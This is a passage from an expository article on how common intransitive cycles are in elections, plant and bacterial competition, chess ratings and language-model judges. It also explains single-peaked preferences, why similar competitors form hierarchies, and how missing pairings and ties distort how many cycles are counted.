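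One of the two American cases is the 2021 election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat the other two candidates by thousands of votes. Worlobah won the seat under the city's rules, which eliminate the weakest candidates one at a time and transfer their votes. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had ranked Arab higher instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

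The other case is a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 voters had changed their minds, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner.

Cycles are more common in small groups. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and 26% had no Condorcet winner. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. In an earlier count of 10,354 polls on the same service, cycles appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

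Few national elections use ranked ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. The 424,413 respondents had rated how much they liked each party or candidate on an eleven-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted these ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. They found no cycle at the top in any of the 212 parliamentary elections and one among the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups that the survey had under-represented. Five of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates (0.06%) formed a cycle.

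Cycles were rare even where the results were close. In the 2017 Dutch survey, 342 people preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD, and 327 preferred the VVD. The VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so reversing both of the other results would create a cycle. That would take 16 more respondents, all ranking GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, and only about 5% of the sample chose that order. Most other rankings that help to reverse one result have no effect on the other or strengthen it.

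### Preferences along a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a condition that rules out cycles. Preferences are *single-peaked* if we can place the options along a line, such as from left to right in politics, so that each voter has a favourite and likes the options on either side of it less the further away they are.

Any three options on the line can be labelled Left, Middle and Right, in order. A voter who prefers Left to Middle must have a favourite to the left of Middle, and so also prefers Middle to Right. If a majority prefers Left to Middle, the same majority prefers Middle to Right and Left to Right, so the three options form a hierarchy. The same argument applies if a majority prefers Right to Middle. A cycle would require Left or Right to beat Middle, so the three options cannot form one. Without ties, a longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles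 are impossible too.

The preferences of Condorcet's three voters aren't single-peaked, however the three options are ordered on a line. Voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle option last, but each option in his example is ranked last by one of the voters.

Large electorates never meet the condition exactly, and a few exceptions can be enough for a cycle. Suppose 49 voters rank the options Left, Middle, Right, another 49 rank them Middle, Right, Left, and three rank them Right, Left, Middle. Only the last three violate the condition. Left beats Middle by 52 to 49, Middle beats Right by 98 to 3, and Right beats Left by 52 to 49. With five more voters in either large group, there would be no cycle. A few exceptions can create a cycle only when the other voters are almost evenly divided.

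Cebra and Strang don't think the condition explains why cycles are so rare, because real voters often break it. Barbaro and Kurella think a looser version is enough. In their data, people gave lower scores to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale, and few put the middle party last. About 80% of the Dutch respondents in 2017 had single-peaked preferences over the three parties above. In most elections, though, the scores reflected two or three underlying dimensions rather than one.

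### Plants that were or weren't seen competing

Ecologists disagree about how common cycles are among plants, partly because they infer who beats whom in different ways. In *Intransitive competition is widespread in plant communities and maintains their species richness* (2015), Soliveres and colleagues used two large data sets, one from drylands and one from farmed grasslands. They found intransitive competition at more than 65% of sites, and it was associated with having more species.

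Soliveres and colleagues inferred competition from which species grow together. If one species is scarce wherever another is abundant, for example, the second may be outcompeting the first. Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues (2017), in *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence without pairwise niche differences*, object that this method assumes that only cycles allow the species to coexist. Species can also coexist because they use different resources or suffer from different diseases.

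Godoy and colleagues measured competition directly by sowing 18 annual plant species in a Californian grassland, each among different densities of the others, and recording how many seeds each plant produced. From this they estimated how much each species harms every other and which species in each pair would displace the other if both had the same needs.

The measure of advantage between two species has two parts. The first is the difference between their ratings, which depend on how many seeds each species produces and how much it crowds its own kind. The second depends on how much the two species harm each other, and only this part can create a cycle.

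The 18 species form 816 triples, of which 126 (15.4%) were cycles. When Godoy and colleagues left out pairs that could live together without help from a third species, the share was 18.9%. Both figures are significantly below the 25% that random wins would produce. The team also calculated that only four of the 261,972 possible combinations of three or more species could persist together stably, and only one of those four contained a cycle. No combination would have persisted if all the species had had the same needs.

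The two teams' percentages aren't comparable, because one team counts sites and the other counts triples of species. A site qualifies if it has any intransitive competition, so Godoy's 18 species, with 126 cycles among them, would qualify too. The teams disagree more about whether the cycles help the species coexist.

### Why mutants seldom complete a cycle

Cycles can be rare. In one experiment with 20 strains of bacteria from a single grain of soil, only 3 of almost 1,000 groups of three strains formed cycles. Park, Pichugin and Traulsen (2020), who cite this experiment in *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, suggest that cycles seldom form when new types arise by mutation from existing ones.

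The simulated population starts with a single type. Occasionally a birth produces a mutant. Its payoffs against the other types are its parent's payoffs plus random amounts, and their payoffs against it are their payoffs against its parent plus random amounts. Individuals with lower payoffs are more likely to die in competition, so some types spread while others die out.

Park and colleagues ran the simulation 5,000 times and looked at triples in which one member of every pair could always displace the other. About one in 30 was a cycle, compared with the one in four expected from random results. Once formed, cycles lasted about as long as hierarchies, so they were rare because they seldom formed.

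This is because a mutant resembles its parent. Suppose type A has a mutant offspring and B is a third type in the population. The three can form a cycle only if A and its offspring get opposite results against B. An unrelated newcomer would get the opposite result to A's against B about half the time, but a mutant with nearly the same payoffs as A usually gets the same result.

Timing is another obstacle, because the third type has to appear before one of the first two dies out. The lizards would have faced the same problem if each colour had needed its own mutation. A third type is more likely to appear in time in a large population, where mutants arise more often. Park and colleagues expect cycles to form more readily when unrelated types come together, for example through migration.

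### Similar competitors form hierarchies

Cebra and Strang show that similarity between competitors suppresses cycles even when the competitors are unrelated. They assume that one competitor's advantage over another depends smoothly on the traits of both, so a tiny change in a trait changes that advantage only slightly.

Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. So if advantage varies smoothly with traits, then among very similar contestants it is close to a weighted sum of one contestant's traits minus the same weighted sum for the other. This approximation is a difference between two ratings, so it has no cyclic part.

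When contestants are less similar, the approximation needs additional terms that multiply traits together. Some of these terms involve only one contestant's traits and just adjust the ratings. The terms that can create a cycle multiply a trait of one contestant by a different trait of the other, as in the disc game. As contestants become more similar, these terms shrink faster than the ratings do because they multiply two small numbers.

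Suppose the advantage of x over y is a difference in skill plus a disc game:

(x₁ − y₁) + (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

If the traits of a large group vary independently around zero with standard deviation *s*, the average square of the rating part is 2*s*², and that of the cyclic part is 2*s*⁴.

| Spread of the traits, *s* | Rating part, squared | Cyclic part, squared | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
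| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00000002 | 0.01% |

Each time the group becomes ten times more similar, the rating part falls by a factor of 100 and the cyclic part by a factor of 10,000. Cebra and Strang prove that the same scaling holds for smooth contests in general, and that the chance of finding any cycle approaches zero as the group becomes more similar.

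The exception is a group that gathers around a point where no small change in traits would give a contestant an advantage over the rest, such as an equilibrium inside the range of possible traits. The straight-line part is zero there, so the rating and cyclic parts both shrink with the fourth power of the spread, and the cyclic share need not fall. If we remove the skill term from the example, only the disc game remains, and the contest is entirely cyclic however similar the contestants are. The exception requires at least two traits, because the cyclic term depends on a pair of them. With only one trait, the group approaches a hierarchy even at such an equilibrium.

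Evolution can lead a population to a hierarchy or leave it with cycles. Selection for speed pushes runners towards a physical limit, where being slightly faster would still help, so similar runners form a hierarchy. But in a case that Cebra and Strang solve exactly, a population without mutation gathers at an interior equilibrium and never loses its cyclic part. In their simulations of games with random smooth payoffs, some populations that started almost entirely cyclic became almost perfectly transitive as their members grew alike.

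The argument fails if a small change can reverse a result, as the loss of immunity to the toxin did in yeast.

### Chess players and automated judges

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for cycles in records of more than a billion online games between people. They grouped players into bands by rating and treated each band as one contestant. One band beat another if its average score in their games was above zero, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1 and weighting the two colours equally. In every year they studied, the bands rated roughly 1300 to 1700 belonged to the most cycles, and the bands of much weaker and much stronger players belonged to fewer. Czarnecki and colleagues found the same spinning-top shape among programs.

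Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many players get stuck at these ratings partly because of cycles, since they face many styles that each require a different response. But most players have ratings in this range anyway, so the overlap doesn't show that cycles hold them back.

Sanjaya and colleagues' method can miss cycles. Each band contains thousands of players with different styles, and averaging hides most of the differences between them. If two bands had never met, they used the result that the ratings predicted, and ratings can't predict a cycle.

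Counting any lead as a win, however small, can also produce false cycles. A band of players rated 10 points above another should win about 51.4% of their games. If there are no draws, the weaker band will still be ahead after 1,200 games about one time in six. Bertrand and colleagues found that apparent cycles among strong players can disappear once each pair has played enough games.

Language models that judge pairs of answers also produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured how often this happened when models compared long answers to the same question. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

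### Missed cycles and false ones

Three contestants form only one triple, while ten form 120, so an election with three serious candidates has little opportunity to produce a cycle. Counting only elections without a Condorcet winner also misses cycles among the candidates below such a winner, which Barbaro and Kurella found in four elections.

Missing pairings hide even more cycles. If each pair of contestants has a one in ten chance of having met, only about one triple in a thousand will have played all three contests. Ballots can have similar gaps. Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, so many ballots don't show which of two unranked candidates the voter prefers.

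How cyclic a game looks also depends on which contestants are compared. Cebra and Strang note that Go looks highly cyclic among programs trained to explore many ways of playing, but transitive among DeepMind's programs, which were trained to win. Finding few cycles among strong players doesn't rule out a cycle with an opponent that nobody has built yet.

Errors in the opposite direction come mostly from close contests, in which luck alone can produce a cycle. Researchers can check for this by *bootstrapping*, drawing many new samples at random from the data and seeing how often the cycle reappears. Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 samples for each election. In the Peruvian presidential election, the only one with a cycle at the top, 74% of the samples had no cycle even before weighting.

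In a ranked-ballot election, on the other hand, the ballots come from everyone who voted, so the votes in Minneapolis did form a cycle. But with a margin of 15 votes, the same people might not have produced a cycle a week later.

Ties can also make cycles seem more common than they are. If each of 32 people is equally likely to prefer either of two options, they tie about 14% of the time, and an option that ties with one rival and beats all the others is not a Condorcet winner. Some of the online polls without a Condorcet winner may therefore contain no cycle. The 2022 paper *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* counts such ties separately in a varied collection of rankings, including results from motor racing and the Tour de France. In 86% of the data sets' elections, one contestant beat all the others, and in another 8%, one tied with at least one rival but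 lost to none. Among rankings of cities, the shares were 37% and 28%.

Survey answers contain many ties because people often give two parties the same score. For the 2003 Icelandic election, about 11% of Barbaro and Kurella's new samples contained a cycle. When they broke the ties by adding a small random amount to every score, the share fell to 2%.
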